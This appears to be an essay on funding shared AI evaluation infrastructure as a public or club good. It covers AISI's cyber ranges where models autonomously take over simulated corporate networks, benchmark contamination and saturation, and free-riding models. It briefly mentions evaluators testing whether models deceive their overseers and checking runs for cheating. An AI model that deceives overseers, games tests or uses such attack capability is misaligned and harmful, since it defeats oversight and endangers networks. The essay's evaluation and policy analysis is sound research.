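# Shared AI evaluation infrastructure as a public good or a joint product, and who pays for it

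## What AI evaluation infrastructure consists of and who uses it

AI evaluation infrastructure is the set of reusable resources for testing AI models: tasks, the software that runs them, controlled environments for observing models at work, records of how well people do on the same tasks, secure access to models, and trained evaluators. Companies and governments use it mainly for pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before its release. They test frontier models, the most capable of their time, to learn, for instance, whether a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen or could break into a company's computers on its own.

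Much AI evaluation infrastructure can be used to test more than one model. An evaluator can build a simulated computer network to test one company's model and reuse it on a competitor's a month later, and people who paid for none of it can read the results. This raises the old economic problem of who pays for things that benefit nearly everybody.

### A simulated attack, from start to finish

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. One of the tests AISI ran, "The Last Ones", is a simulated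 corporate network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

The network had to exist before the model arrived. AISI had begun with capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the player breaks into a vulnerable server and looks for a hidden string of text. These are easy to mark because a program only has to check whether the string is right. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained why the institute's cyber team was moving on from these puzzles. They mostly run on Linux servers, in a handful of software containers that can all connect to one another, and they seldom include anything that would detect an intruder. An attacker in a real company's network has to explore, follow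 leads that go nowhere, and apply what he learns on one machine to another.

The team therefore turned to cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks used as testbeds (controlled environments for setting a model tasks and observing it). It ran many virtual machines on powerful physical servers, with firewalls between the machines and more than one operating system. The designers also have to make the network's contents fit together, so that a stray PDF in one part might reveal the layout of another. Ranges were already on sale, but mostly for training people, and Ghanem found that they tended to steer the player towards a single weakness. He suggested that good ranges are rare because the people who could build a realistic copy of a company's network are busy defending the real one. The American security firm SpecterOps designed and built the ranges behind AISI's research on multi-step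 attacks, according to an acknowledgement from AISI on *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a page where the firm offers similar networks to AI companies and governments.

Anthropic supplied the model, Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's staff gave it an objective, initial access to the network and a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), then counted how many of the 32 steps it completed. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model took over the entire network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

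This finding is limited because nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms in a real one. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but said it could not tell how the model would perform against good defences.

AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement, and security experts cited them widely. The institute used them to urge organisations to adopt the basic protections recommended by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's computer security agency. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, took the same findings as support for their view in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests without active defenders were becoming too easy.

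AISI then used the network again, without having to rebuild it. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. By July, AISI was running open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, through the same 32 steps to see how far they trailed closed models. The extra runs were cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the cost of a full run, at the developers' advertised prices, as about $85 for each of two Anthropic models, $46 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures exclude staff and servers.

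AISI did have to build a harder successor, "Zero Energy". It took five months, and the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The builders did not deliberately include a way to break in. SpecterOps helped again, and the NCSC helped review the security design. At the start of December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the same cost.

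Some of that success may be due to a misconfigured router, which, as Help Net Security noted, gave the models a better starting position than the designers had intended. Five months of work and an outside review had not caught the error. The NCSC still acted on the result. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told British organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He also pointed out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

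A testbed of this kind takes months of scarce labour to build and very little to reuse. It can stop being informative within weeks, so whoever funds it has to keep paying.

### The components

Seven components make up the infrastructure, and the April test drew on all of them in some form.

Task suites are collections of problems with a known way of marking the answers. Besides its ranges, AISI keeps 96 narrower cyber tasks, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering. It uses 70 of them for comparisons over time. The 18 easiest of these are for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest require at least ten years in the field.

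Testing software, such as AISI's Inspect framework, gives a model the tasks, passes its commands to the machines and records what happens. When a team makes hundreds or thousands of runs, nobody can read all the logs, so automatic graders summarise how far the model got and where it got stuck.

The simulated networks are testbeds, and AISI had two in spring 2026. One of them, "Cooling Tower", centres on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment.

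A score such as "22 steps out of 32" is hard to interpret without a human baseline, which gives some idea of what the same work demands of a person. Baseline data is limited. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its narrow tasks, relied on estimates for the rest, and had only a few timings for the six longest. Public capture-the-flag contests provide free baselines because hundreds of people have already tried the puzzles, but participants often post their solutions online, where they can end up in a model's training data.

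Secure access is the component that only a developer can supply. Testers of dangerous capabilities often want a version of the model with its safeguards switched off before anyone else has it, and the developer wants to prevent leaks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for rigorous outside checks on AI companies, observes that most third-party assessment still relies on public information, and that developers who do give access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. Testers also often have little time before a release, which is partly why AISI invested early in automated tests that are ready when the model arrives.

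Evaluations still need expert staff. Ghanem described specialists giving a model a hard task, offering hints to find out how close it was to a solution, and marking malware by hand because that was still the quickest way to judge it. AISI has roughly 100 employees from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, many of whom turned down far better pay in industry.

The last component is published results. Without them, the rest would be of little use to anyone outside the organizations that run the evaluations. Not all results are published. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies.

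### The organisations

The frontier laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the models, test them with their own teams and decide which outsiders get access. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. One such evaluator, the research non-profit METR, measures the length of software tasks that models can complete on their own. Another, Apollo Research, is best known for testing whether models deceive the people overseeing them. Some evaluators are commercial. Irregular, for example, has its own suite of long attack scenarios and a system for scoring them, described in its *Introducing SOLVE+*.

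AISI, a government body set up in November 2023, has no regulatory power, so it relies on developers to share their models voluntarily. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was smaller than AISI in the spring of 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are AI developers. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists what those members want from outside testers: confirmation of their own results, a check by different methods, and extra expertise or staff when they are short of either. It adds that few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely. Brundage and colleagues want philanthropic funders, meaning foundations and wealthy donors, to join governments and AI companies in paying for research that would make deeper audits feasible.

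Many users of the results are not on this list, such as a hospital deciding how fast to patch its servers or an insurer pricing a policy.

### The economic terms

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others, as with a weather forecast. A good is excludable if its supplier can keep out people who don't pay, as a cinema does.

A pure public good is non-rival and non-excludable. Street lighting comes close, because a lamp lights the pavement for everyone who passes and can't be switched off only for those who didn't contribute. A club good, such as a private swimming pool, is shared by members who can exclude outsiders.

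Someone free rides when they pay less for a good than it is worth to them because other people's payments supply it. Suppose six flats share a light on the stairs. If one household always replaces the bulb, the other five get the light for free. None of them has to be especially selfish, since each has a reason to wait and see whether somebody else will replace it. If all six wait, the stairs stay dark, even though every household would happily have paid a sixth of the price of a bulb.

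A joint product is an activity that yields both a private benefit to whoever undertakes it and a public benefit to others. A flu jab, for example, protects the person who has it and makes that person less likely to infect the neighbours. Most people have the jab for their own sake, and their neighbours benefit without any appeal to public spirit.

AISI's published finding about Mythos Preview is much like a public good, since any company could read it and act on it. The simulated network is closer to a club good, because AISI decides who gets to use it. The work as a whole is more like a joint product, because it also benefited the organisations that did it. Anthropic had independent testers examine its model, the British government learned early what attackers might soon be able to do, and SpecterOps got an endorsement for its sales page.

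Which comparison fits best affects who will pay for evaluation. If evaluation is like the stairs, too few people will probably pay, even though everyone benefits. The flu jab is a more hopeful comparison because people buy it partly to protect themselves, though they have no particular reason to buy as much protection as their neighbours would like. This leaves open whether private gains would change who pays for evaluation, and whether the tests those payers would find worth buying are the ones everyone else needs.

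## Which parts can be shared without loss and which can be withheld

Anyone can download Inspect, the software AISI uses to run its tests, and one person's use doesn't limit anyone else's. The AISI staff who read the test logs can only work on a limited number of models at a time. Economists would put these two parts of evaluation infrastructure in different categories, so it makes little sense to ask whether the infrastructure as a whole is a public good before classifying its parts.

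### Sorting the components

Economists classify goods by rivalry and excludability. A good that is both rival and excludable, such as a loaf of bread, is a private good.

| Component | Does use leave less for others? | Can the owner keep others out? | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source testing software | No. Another copy costs almost nothing | No, once the code is public | Pure public good |
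| Published test questions | Not at once, but developers can train on them and spoil them for everyone | No | Public good that wears out |
| Private test questions | Very little, provided nobody leaks them | Yes, by keeping the files | Club good |
| Testbeds | Only server time, and several teams can run copies | Yes, by refusing a login or charging for one | Club good |
| Records of human performance | No. A recorded time serves any number of readers | Only before publication | Pure public good once published |
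| Evaluators' time | Yes. A week spent on one model is a week lost to another | Yes, by contract | Private good |
| Access to an unreleased model | A little. Each tester takes up the developer's time and adds a risk of leaks | Yes, and only the developer can let anyone in | Club good with one gatekeeper |
| Published results | No. Any number of people can read them | Only before publication | Pure public good once published |

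These labels are approximate. The economist James Buchanan conceded in his chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods* that no real good fits the pure definition exactly. His example was a fire station, which serves the whole town but protects the people next door better. Similarly, anyone can read a finding about attacks on corporate networks, but it is worth more to a bank than to a farm. People who agree to share the cost may therefore still disagree about where to put the station or which dangers to test for.

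Buchanan also thought that the theory should apply to any good a community decides to supply jointly, regardless of its physical nature. This is useful here because many of the answers in the third column reflect choices. AISI could publish the files for its simulated networks, and METR could stop publishing its analysis code.

Testing software is the easiest component to give away. METR, for instance, runs its own tests in AISI's Inspect. But testing still costs money even when the software is free. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that open AI models are of little use without computing power and energy, which makes them closer to impure public goods or club goods. Inspect needs far less computing power than a frontier model, but its users still have to find tasks and pay for the model they are testing.

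Evaluators' time is at the other extreme. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Its staff first try the model on a small set of tasks, then launch about 1,000 runs. These could in theory finish in a day, but software breaks, tasks need repairs and several people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the usual duration at one to two weeks at least. METR has to skip some models, and the same page lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those without a result. More money helps only up to a point, because few people can do the work.

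Human baselines are expensive to collect but safe to publish, because revealing that an expert needed nine hours for a task doesn't help a model solve it. METR pays skilled people to attempt its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. A commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that the still incomplete baselines for two of METR's task collections had taken several researcher-years of work. Another organisation could use those times for free if it also had the tasks.

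Published results ought to be just as easy to share, but they often lack the details readers need to check them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 results from 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, and 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases.

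### Why test questions spoil

Sharing a test question can make the test less reliable, because the question and its solution may get into the training data of the model being tested, as those of public hacking contests can. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model can do well by remembering the answer.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express the loss in a formula. The usefulness of one question for telling the best models apart is

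d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the question has become known to developers or their models. The function φ peaks when difficulty and ability match, because a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, can't separate them. Suppose φ is 1 for a well-pitched question. If nobody has seen it, its usefulness is 1. If z rises to 0.8, only 0.2 remains, although not a word of the question has changed. The validity of a whole benchmark is the weighted sum of these values.

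Esposito and Zhang describe a benchmark that serves as a public standard as non-rival and non-excludable. It is non-rival in the short term, since two companies can run the same public test without interfering with each other. By their own formula, it becomes less so over a year or two, because every repost of the questions and answers can raise z for all later users, though each repost does little damage on its own.

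OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, in August 2024, after asking software engineers to review 1,699 existing problems and keeping 500. Each problem came from a real bug report in an open-source project, and the model had to write a fix that passed tests it couldn't see. Developers came to report scores on it routinely when they announced new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its scores and advised other developers to do the same.

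OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for contamination in which GPT-5 questioned three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. In one case Google's model did this when given only the task's identification number.

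OpenAI also audited 138 problems that one of its older models had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the problem never mentioned. These were the hard cases, so the rate for the full set was probably much lower. Even so, the audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved all the rest would have scored about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%, which left hardly any room to measure honest progress. OpenAI competes on this benchmark and has an interest in its reputation, but the examples it published implicate its own model too.

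The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI helped to fund. Only twelve of the 338 problems are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Withholding the rest makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it also prevents outside mathematicians from checking them.

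In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Public access would not necessarily have exposed these errors sooner, since SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months when OpenAI published its audit. But anyone who suspected a mistake in SWE-bench Verified could check it themselves.

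Secrecy also prevents other people from reusing the work. Esposito and Zhang complain that companies pay separately to solve the same evaluation problems and contribute nothing to a shared pool. They recommend keeping the current questions secret while publishing the procedures: who wrote the questions, how the organisation tests for leaks and when it retires a question. This seems a sensible compromise, although outsiders would still have to trust whoever held the secret questions.

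Even a test set kept as a club good can leak when club members use it. To test a model, an evaluator has to send it the questions, and the model often runs on someone else's computers. For open models, METR therefore looks for a hosting company that agrees not to keep the data from its private tasks.

### A simulation of secret tests

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026) used a simulated market to examine whether secret tests give customers a more accurate picture of the models they buy, because nobody can run the real market once with public tests and again with secret ones. The researchers, from Stanford and the University of British Columbia, modelled six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds. In one version, language models made the decisions of the developers, regulator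 and funders, while the customers and media followed fixed rules. In a second version, everyone followed fixed rules.

Each developer's model has six abilities, including reasoning, coding and knowledge. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities, with random error. Customпер satisfaction is also a weighted average of them, with weights that reflect what customers need. Developers never see a benchmark's exact weights, but they learn about them from their scores and invest accordingly. The researchers then measured the gap between each score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched that benchmark.

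When private versions replaced 13 public benchmarks, the gap narrowed on ten and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs with language models in charge. Across 50 runs of the version with fixed rules, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks.

The explanation is that the simulation gives a private test hidden questions that reward a slightly different mix of abilities from the public ones. Take a model with invented scores of 50 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning. If a public clinical test gives knowledge 65% of the weight and reasoning 35%, the model scores 60.5. If the private version weights them equally, the same model scores 65. The model is no more useful to a doctor, so if the public score already overstated its usefulness, the private score overstates it more. If the private version instead gives more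 weight to the model's weaker abilities, the score falls and any overstatement shrinks.

The simulation by Dave and colleagues provides little evidence that private tests would stop developers from training for the test. When they hid the questions but left the weights alone, the consistent pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs. In the fixed-rule version, at least 93% of the change came from scoring the same models differently rather than from developers building better ones.

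The results also depend on which benchmarks the market starts with and on the researchers' own estimates of what customers need. The simulation leaves out developers' internal tests for dangerous capabilities, which are closer to the pre-deployment evaluations discussed here than a commercial leaderboard. The researchers present it as a way to generate hypotheses and state that it "predicts no real market". One hypothesis that still seems worth testing is that a secret test may measure something other than what is in its public description. Someone independent ought to compare the two.

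### Tests wear out

A secret test can still become useless as models improve. Once the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, its scores no longer distinguish them, and researchers call the test saturated. An accountant would treat this loss of value as depreciation.

Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, 14 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems, because Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 and removed seven, as listed in the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). But even if all 19 had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the old set, so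 these changes can't explain most of the rise.

METR has also struggled to keep its tasks hard enough to measure new models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

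The LessWrong post argued that METR had the money to add longer tasks and should just add them. LawrenceC, who works at METR, replied that long tasks are hard to make and that money is only part of the problem. METR and Epoch had built a new task set, MirrorCode, together, and models seemed to have partly saturated it before it was finished.

Esposito and Zhang's model shows what it takes to keep up. If B is the validity of a benchmark this year, δ (delta) is the share it loses in a year and A is what new work adds, then next year's validity is

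(1 − δ) × B + A

Validity stays level only when A = δ × B. To turn this into a budget, value the suite at what it would cost to replace, and assume that a dollar of spending always buys a dollar's worth of equally useful tasks. The rule becomes:

yearly spending = depreciation rate × value of the stock

If a suite cost $20m to build and its tasks last five years on average, a fifth of them wear out each year, and upkeep costs 0.2 × $20m = $4m a year. If the tasks last 14 months, as Tier 4 did, the yearly rate is 12/14, or about 0.86, and upkeep costs about $17.1m a year. Over five years, upkeep totals $20m in the first case and about $86m in the second.

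If a funder expects the longer life but gets the shorter one, spending $4m a year would let the stock shrink until yearly wear matched yearly spending, at about $4.7m ($4m ÷ 0.86). The funder would still own a $20m suite on paper, but less than a quarter of it would be useful.

By the same calculation, publishing a suite would cost an extra $13.1m a year if it cut the suite's life from five years to 14 months. That might be worth paying if enough people checked and reused the tasks. Secrecy saves much less if models would outgrow the tasks in 14 months anyway. Once a question is no longer informative, its owner can publish it at almost no cost.

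These figures probably understate costs. Tests can fail all at once, so spending may be uneven. Esposito and Zhang also expect each replacement to cost more than the last, because fewer people can write questions that challenge a better model. Their evidence comes from micro1, a platform that hires professionals for AI training and evaluation. The premium over workers' usual pay was about 28 percentage points larger for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This shows that hard tasks cost more at a given time, which gives the prediction some support but doesn't prove that costs will rise over time. Other parts of the infrastructure, such as testing software, should last longer than the questions.

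### The model itself

Governments, charities and companies can all pay for tasks, software and testbeds, but they can buy an unreleased model only from its developer. After release, outsiders can usually pay to use the model, and anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight one, but by then the developer has already decided to release it.

Even after agreeing to give testers access, developers can limit which version they see and for how long. METR had only limited time with Mythos Preview in March. Its evaluations take at least a week or two, and with an unreleased model its staff also have to set up access controls and sort out unfamiliar software. If access ends early, having more tasks won't make up for the lost time. Developers may be strict because they fear leaks, but an outsider can't easily tell whether they are being cautious or trying to avoid bad news.

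Governments face the same obstacle, and most had no access to Mythos Preview for safety testing. Evaluators have tried to agree on reasonable terms. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. Evaluators can use the standard to argue for better access, but they can't make a developer provide it. A well-funded evaluator could have its tests, testbed and staff ready and still need permission from the company it was supposed to examine.

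## What happens if evaluation is a pure public good

Testing needs funding even when a developer gives testers access. Published results and open-source testing software are close to pure public goods, and some researchers treat frontier evaluation as a whole the same way. If they are right, laboratories left to themselves will spend far too little on it, and a modest government grant may not raise total spending at all.

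### The argument for public funding

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes the broader version of the argument. A company that takes safety measures pays for them out of its own profits, but much of the benefit goes to other people, including everyone an accident would have harmed. Companies and countries therefore have a reason to free ride. The report compares safe AI with a stable climate, which no country can keep to itself. It counts open-source evaluation tools among the things people can share widely without loss, although these tools, unlike clean air, need somebody to build and maintain them.

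Blomquist and colleagues also warn that some evaluation work may help make models more capable, which gives governments a reason to keep it secret. They add that if safety becomes everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that could do the most about it might feel less responsible. Companies might also invest less if they expected to have to share whatever they paid for. Their report recommends no particular policy and ends with a list of research questions.

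Esposito and Zhang are more definite. They want governments to fund frontier benchmarks through new institutes, as they fund national measurement standards through the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States and the National Physical Laboratory in Britain. The institutes would be independent of the companies they tested and would have programmes to recruit the few experts who can write hard enough questions.

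Their case rests on a comparison between what society gains from a valid benchmark and what its producer can keep. Let V(B) be the value to society of a benchmark with validity B, I the investment in it, C(I) the cost of that investment, and α (alpha) the share of the value that the producer captures. Society does best when

V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

which means investing until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of benefit. The producer stops when

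α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

If α is 0.2, the producer stops while another dollar would still bring society five dollars of benefit.

The proof is sound but shows less than it seems to, because underinvestment follows automatically once α is below 1. The size of the gap depends on α, which nobody has measured and which Esposito and Zhang list among their open questions. If α were 0.95, the problem would hardly justify a new institute. Their model also has only one producer, so it can't show what happens when several companies each wait for the others. The older theory of public goods is more useful for that.

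### How much evaluation there should be

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the theory its modern form in 1954. Someone buying a private good only has to compare its price with what it is worth to him. With a non-rival good such as a published test result, one has to add up what another dollar of testing is worth to everybody who can use it. Samuelson's condition for the right amount is

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

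where MB is each person's marginal benefit, the value to them of one more unit, and MC is the marginal cost of supplying it. Cornes and Itaya (2004), in *Models with Two or More Public Goods*, derive the condition by imagining a planner who maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare with limited resources. The weights cancel out, so the same condition holds whomever the planner favours.

People who act separately don't calculate this sum. Each stops paying when their own marginal benefit falls to the marginal cost, and anyone whose marginal benefit is already below it pays nothing.

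The figures in this example are invented. Let Q be everyone's total spending on evaluation, in millions of dollars a year. In the same units, that evaluation is worth 40 ln Q to laboratory A, 25 ln Q to laboratory B, 15 ln Q to laboratory C and 120 ln Q to the outside public. Because ln is the natural logarithm, every doubling of Q is worth the same amount to a given party, about $28m a year for laboratory A. Each extra dollar is therefore worth less than the one before, and A's marginal benefit is 40/Q.

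| Who chooses the total | When they stop | Total ($m a year) | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory separately | 40/Q = 1 | 40 | A pays everything |
| The three laboratories together | 80/Q = 1 | 80 | Whatever split they agree |
| Laboratories and public together | 200/Q = 1 | 200 | Whatever split they agree |
| Each laboratory separately, after a state grant of 30 | 40/Q = 1 | 40 | The state pays 30 and A pays 10 |

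When total spending is $40m a year, another dollar is worth 62.5 cents to B and 37.5 cents to C, so neither contributes, even though that dollar would be worth five dollars to everyone combined. Raising the total to $200m would cost another $160m a year and bring about $322m in extra benefits, so the group misses out on a net gain of about $162m a year by acting separately.

The public has more at stake than all the laboratories combined but pays nothing, because it isn't a single buyer. Suppose it has 60 million people. At a total of 40, another dollar of evaluation is worth $3 to them together and about five millionths of a cent to each.

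### Why the biggest beneficiary pays

The explanation for why A pays the whole bill comes from a theory of military alliances. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Olson and Zeckhauser tried to explain why the larger members of NATO spent a bigger share of their income on defence than the smaller ones. They suspected that each country was following its own interests, though some people credited American virtue.

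The same reasoning applies to the three laboratories. If each were the only laboratory, A would spend 40 on evaluation, B 25 and C 15. If they all paid these amounts into a common pool, the total would be 80. But at 80 the last dollar is worth only 50 cents to A, 31 cents to B and 19 cents to C, so they all have a reason to cut back. C won't pay once the total exceeds 15, and B won't pay once it exceeds 25. A therefore pays for all 40 and gets half of the laboratories' total benefit.

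B would pay nothing even if it valued evaluation at 39 ln Q, nearly as much as A does. The result is this extreme because the example leaves out income effects, meaning changes in what a laboratory wants to buy as it gets richer or poorer. Olson and Zeckhauser show that with income effects the burden is less lopsided but still falls too heavily on the larger member. For example, two countries may have citizens with the same tastes and incomes, but one has twice the population. If the larger country pays exactly twice as much for their common defence, another tank is still worth twice as much to it because it has twice as many people to protect, so either it will want to buy more or its neighbour will want to buy less.

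They found one exception, which is that in a war or a similar emergency, a country may want so much more defence that it doesn't cut its own spending when its allies spend more. Britain kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while the United States mobilised. A serious AI accident might have a similar effect on laboratories for a while.

The evidence from NATO fits the theory moderately well. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, and Luxembourg, the smallest member, spent 1.7%. Across the 14 countries in the data, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match. Portugal had the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share, 7.7%, but it was trying to suppress an independence movement in Angola, which gave it a private reason for having an army.

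When there is more than one public good, people who pay separately also tend to buy the wrong mix. In an example from Cornes and Itaya, two people like two public goods, but each has a different favourite. Suppose one of them has 60% of their combined income. Each then pays only for their own favourite, and the richer person's favourite gets 60% of the money. By my calculation from their formulas, the last dollar spent on it is worth $1.33 to the two of them together, while a dollar spent on the other good would be worth $1.75. Shifting some money to the other good, with a side payment, could make both better off without any increase in total spending. Similarly, if the laboratory that pays for shared evaluation worries more about cyberattacks than about biological weapons, it may fund too few biological tests even for the money available.

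### Why a grant may change nothing

Suppose a government spends $30m a year on evaluation. Laboratory A still wants total spending of $40m, so it cuts its own payment from $40m to $10m. The total stays at $40m, and the government has in effect given $30m to A's shareholders.

A larger grant would raise total spending once it had replaced everything A was paying. A grant of 60 would bring the total to 60, and the laboratories would pay nothing. To reach the social optimum, the government would have to pay the full 200. If it counted only the benefits to its own public, it would pay only 120.

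This is an instance of the neutrality theorem, which Peter Warr proved in 1983 and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian extended in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). If income is transferred among people who already contribute to a public good, and nobody loses more than they were contributing, the transfer changes neither the total amount of the good nor what anyone spends on everything else.

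The running example can't show this because only A contributes, so this one uses two other invented companies with $90m each. Each pays for evaluation until their combined spending equals the money it has left. They pay $30m each, so the total is $60m and each has $60m left. If $20m moves from one company to the other before they pay, the poorer one has $70m and pays $10m, and the richer one has $110m and pays $50m. The total is still $60m, and each company still has $60m left.

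The total depends on the contributors' combined income, however they divide it, because each contributor's choice depends only on its own income plus what the others have paid. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2019) proves this by adding up the contributors' choices. Here the combined income is 180, which has to cover the evaluation total and the money each of the two companies has left. These three amounts are equal, so each is 60.

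A tax has the same effect as a transfer. If the government takes 15 from each company and spends the 30 on evaluation, each company cuts its payment by 15 and the total remains 60, which is called full crowding out.

The theorem's neutrality result can fail if a transfer makes one company stop contributing. If the transfer between the two companies is 40, the poorer company pays nothing, the richer one pays 65, and the total rises to 65. Neutrality also fails if the money comes from people who weren't contributing, which includes most taxpayers. If outside taxpayers gave a grant of 30, the two companies would pay 20 each, for a total of 70 including the grant. Two-thirds of the grant would replace private money, and the rest would increase total funding.

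In the running example, crowding out is complete wherever the grant comes from, because A's wealth doesn't affect how much evaluation it wants. That assumption is probably closer to the truth for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, since a few million dollars more or less is unlikely to change how much testing it thinks it needs.

Economists have doubted the theory for decades, mostly because people don't give to charity as it implies. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that in the pure model the fraction of people who contribute shrinks towards zero as the economy grows, which is plainly not true of charity. Bernheim (1986) examined the assumption that people care about their own contributions only for their effect on the total, called its implications "untenable", and suggested that economists look again at why people give. Barbieri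 and Malueg left people's motives unchanged and found that crowding out could still be less than, equal to or more than one for one when contributors have private information.

### Predictions to check against the money

If evaluation is a pure public good, total spending should be far below what it's worth to everyone who benefits. This is hard to check directly because nobody has measured that value. It would be indirect evidence if tests went unfunded even though they would cost little compared with the harm they could prevent.

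If evaluation is a pure public good, we should also expect the laboratory with the most to gain to pay for nearly all of the shared evaluation, and its competitors to pay almost nothing. Several laboratories making large payments at the same time would be evidence against the simplest form of the theory.

Finally, each dollar a government or charity spends on evaluation should lead laboratories to spend a dollar less. Public and private spending could both rise if more capable models made evaluation more valuable to everyone, so rising budgets wouldn't disprove crowding out. A better test would be whether a laboratory cut its spending after someone else began paying for the same work.

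### A few companies that keep meeting

These predictions assume that each laboratory takes the others' payments as given. Olson and Zeckhauser thought this was reasonable for NATO, since an American threat to disarm wouldn't have been very believable. But they warned that small groups of firms can behave differently. There are only a few frontier laboratories, and many of them meet through the Frontier Model Forum. A laboratory that expects to deal with the same competitors next year might pay its share to keep them paying theirs.

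In the running example, this is possible but awkward. The obvious deal, dividing the joint optimum of $80m according to benefits, would have A pay $40m, B $25m and C $15m, but it would leave both B and C worse off than before. B already gets $40m of evaluation for free, and doubling that is worth only about $17.3m to B, less than the $25m it would pay.

A split of 58, 14 and 8 would make all three better off, by about $9.7m a year for A, $3.3m for B and $2.4m for C. A would still pay nearly three-quarters of the cost while receiving half of the laboratories' benefits. Olson and Zeckhauser saw the same weakness in large countries, which cannot easily threaten to withhold something they want more than anyone else does.

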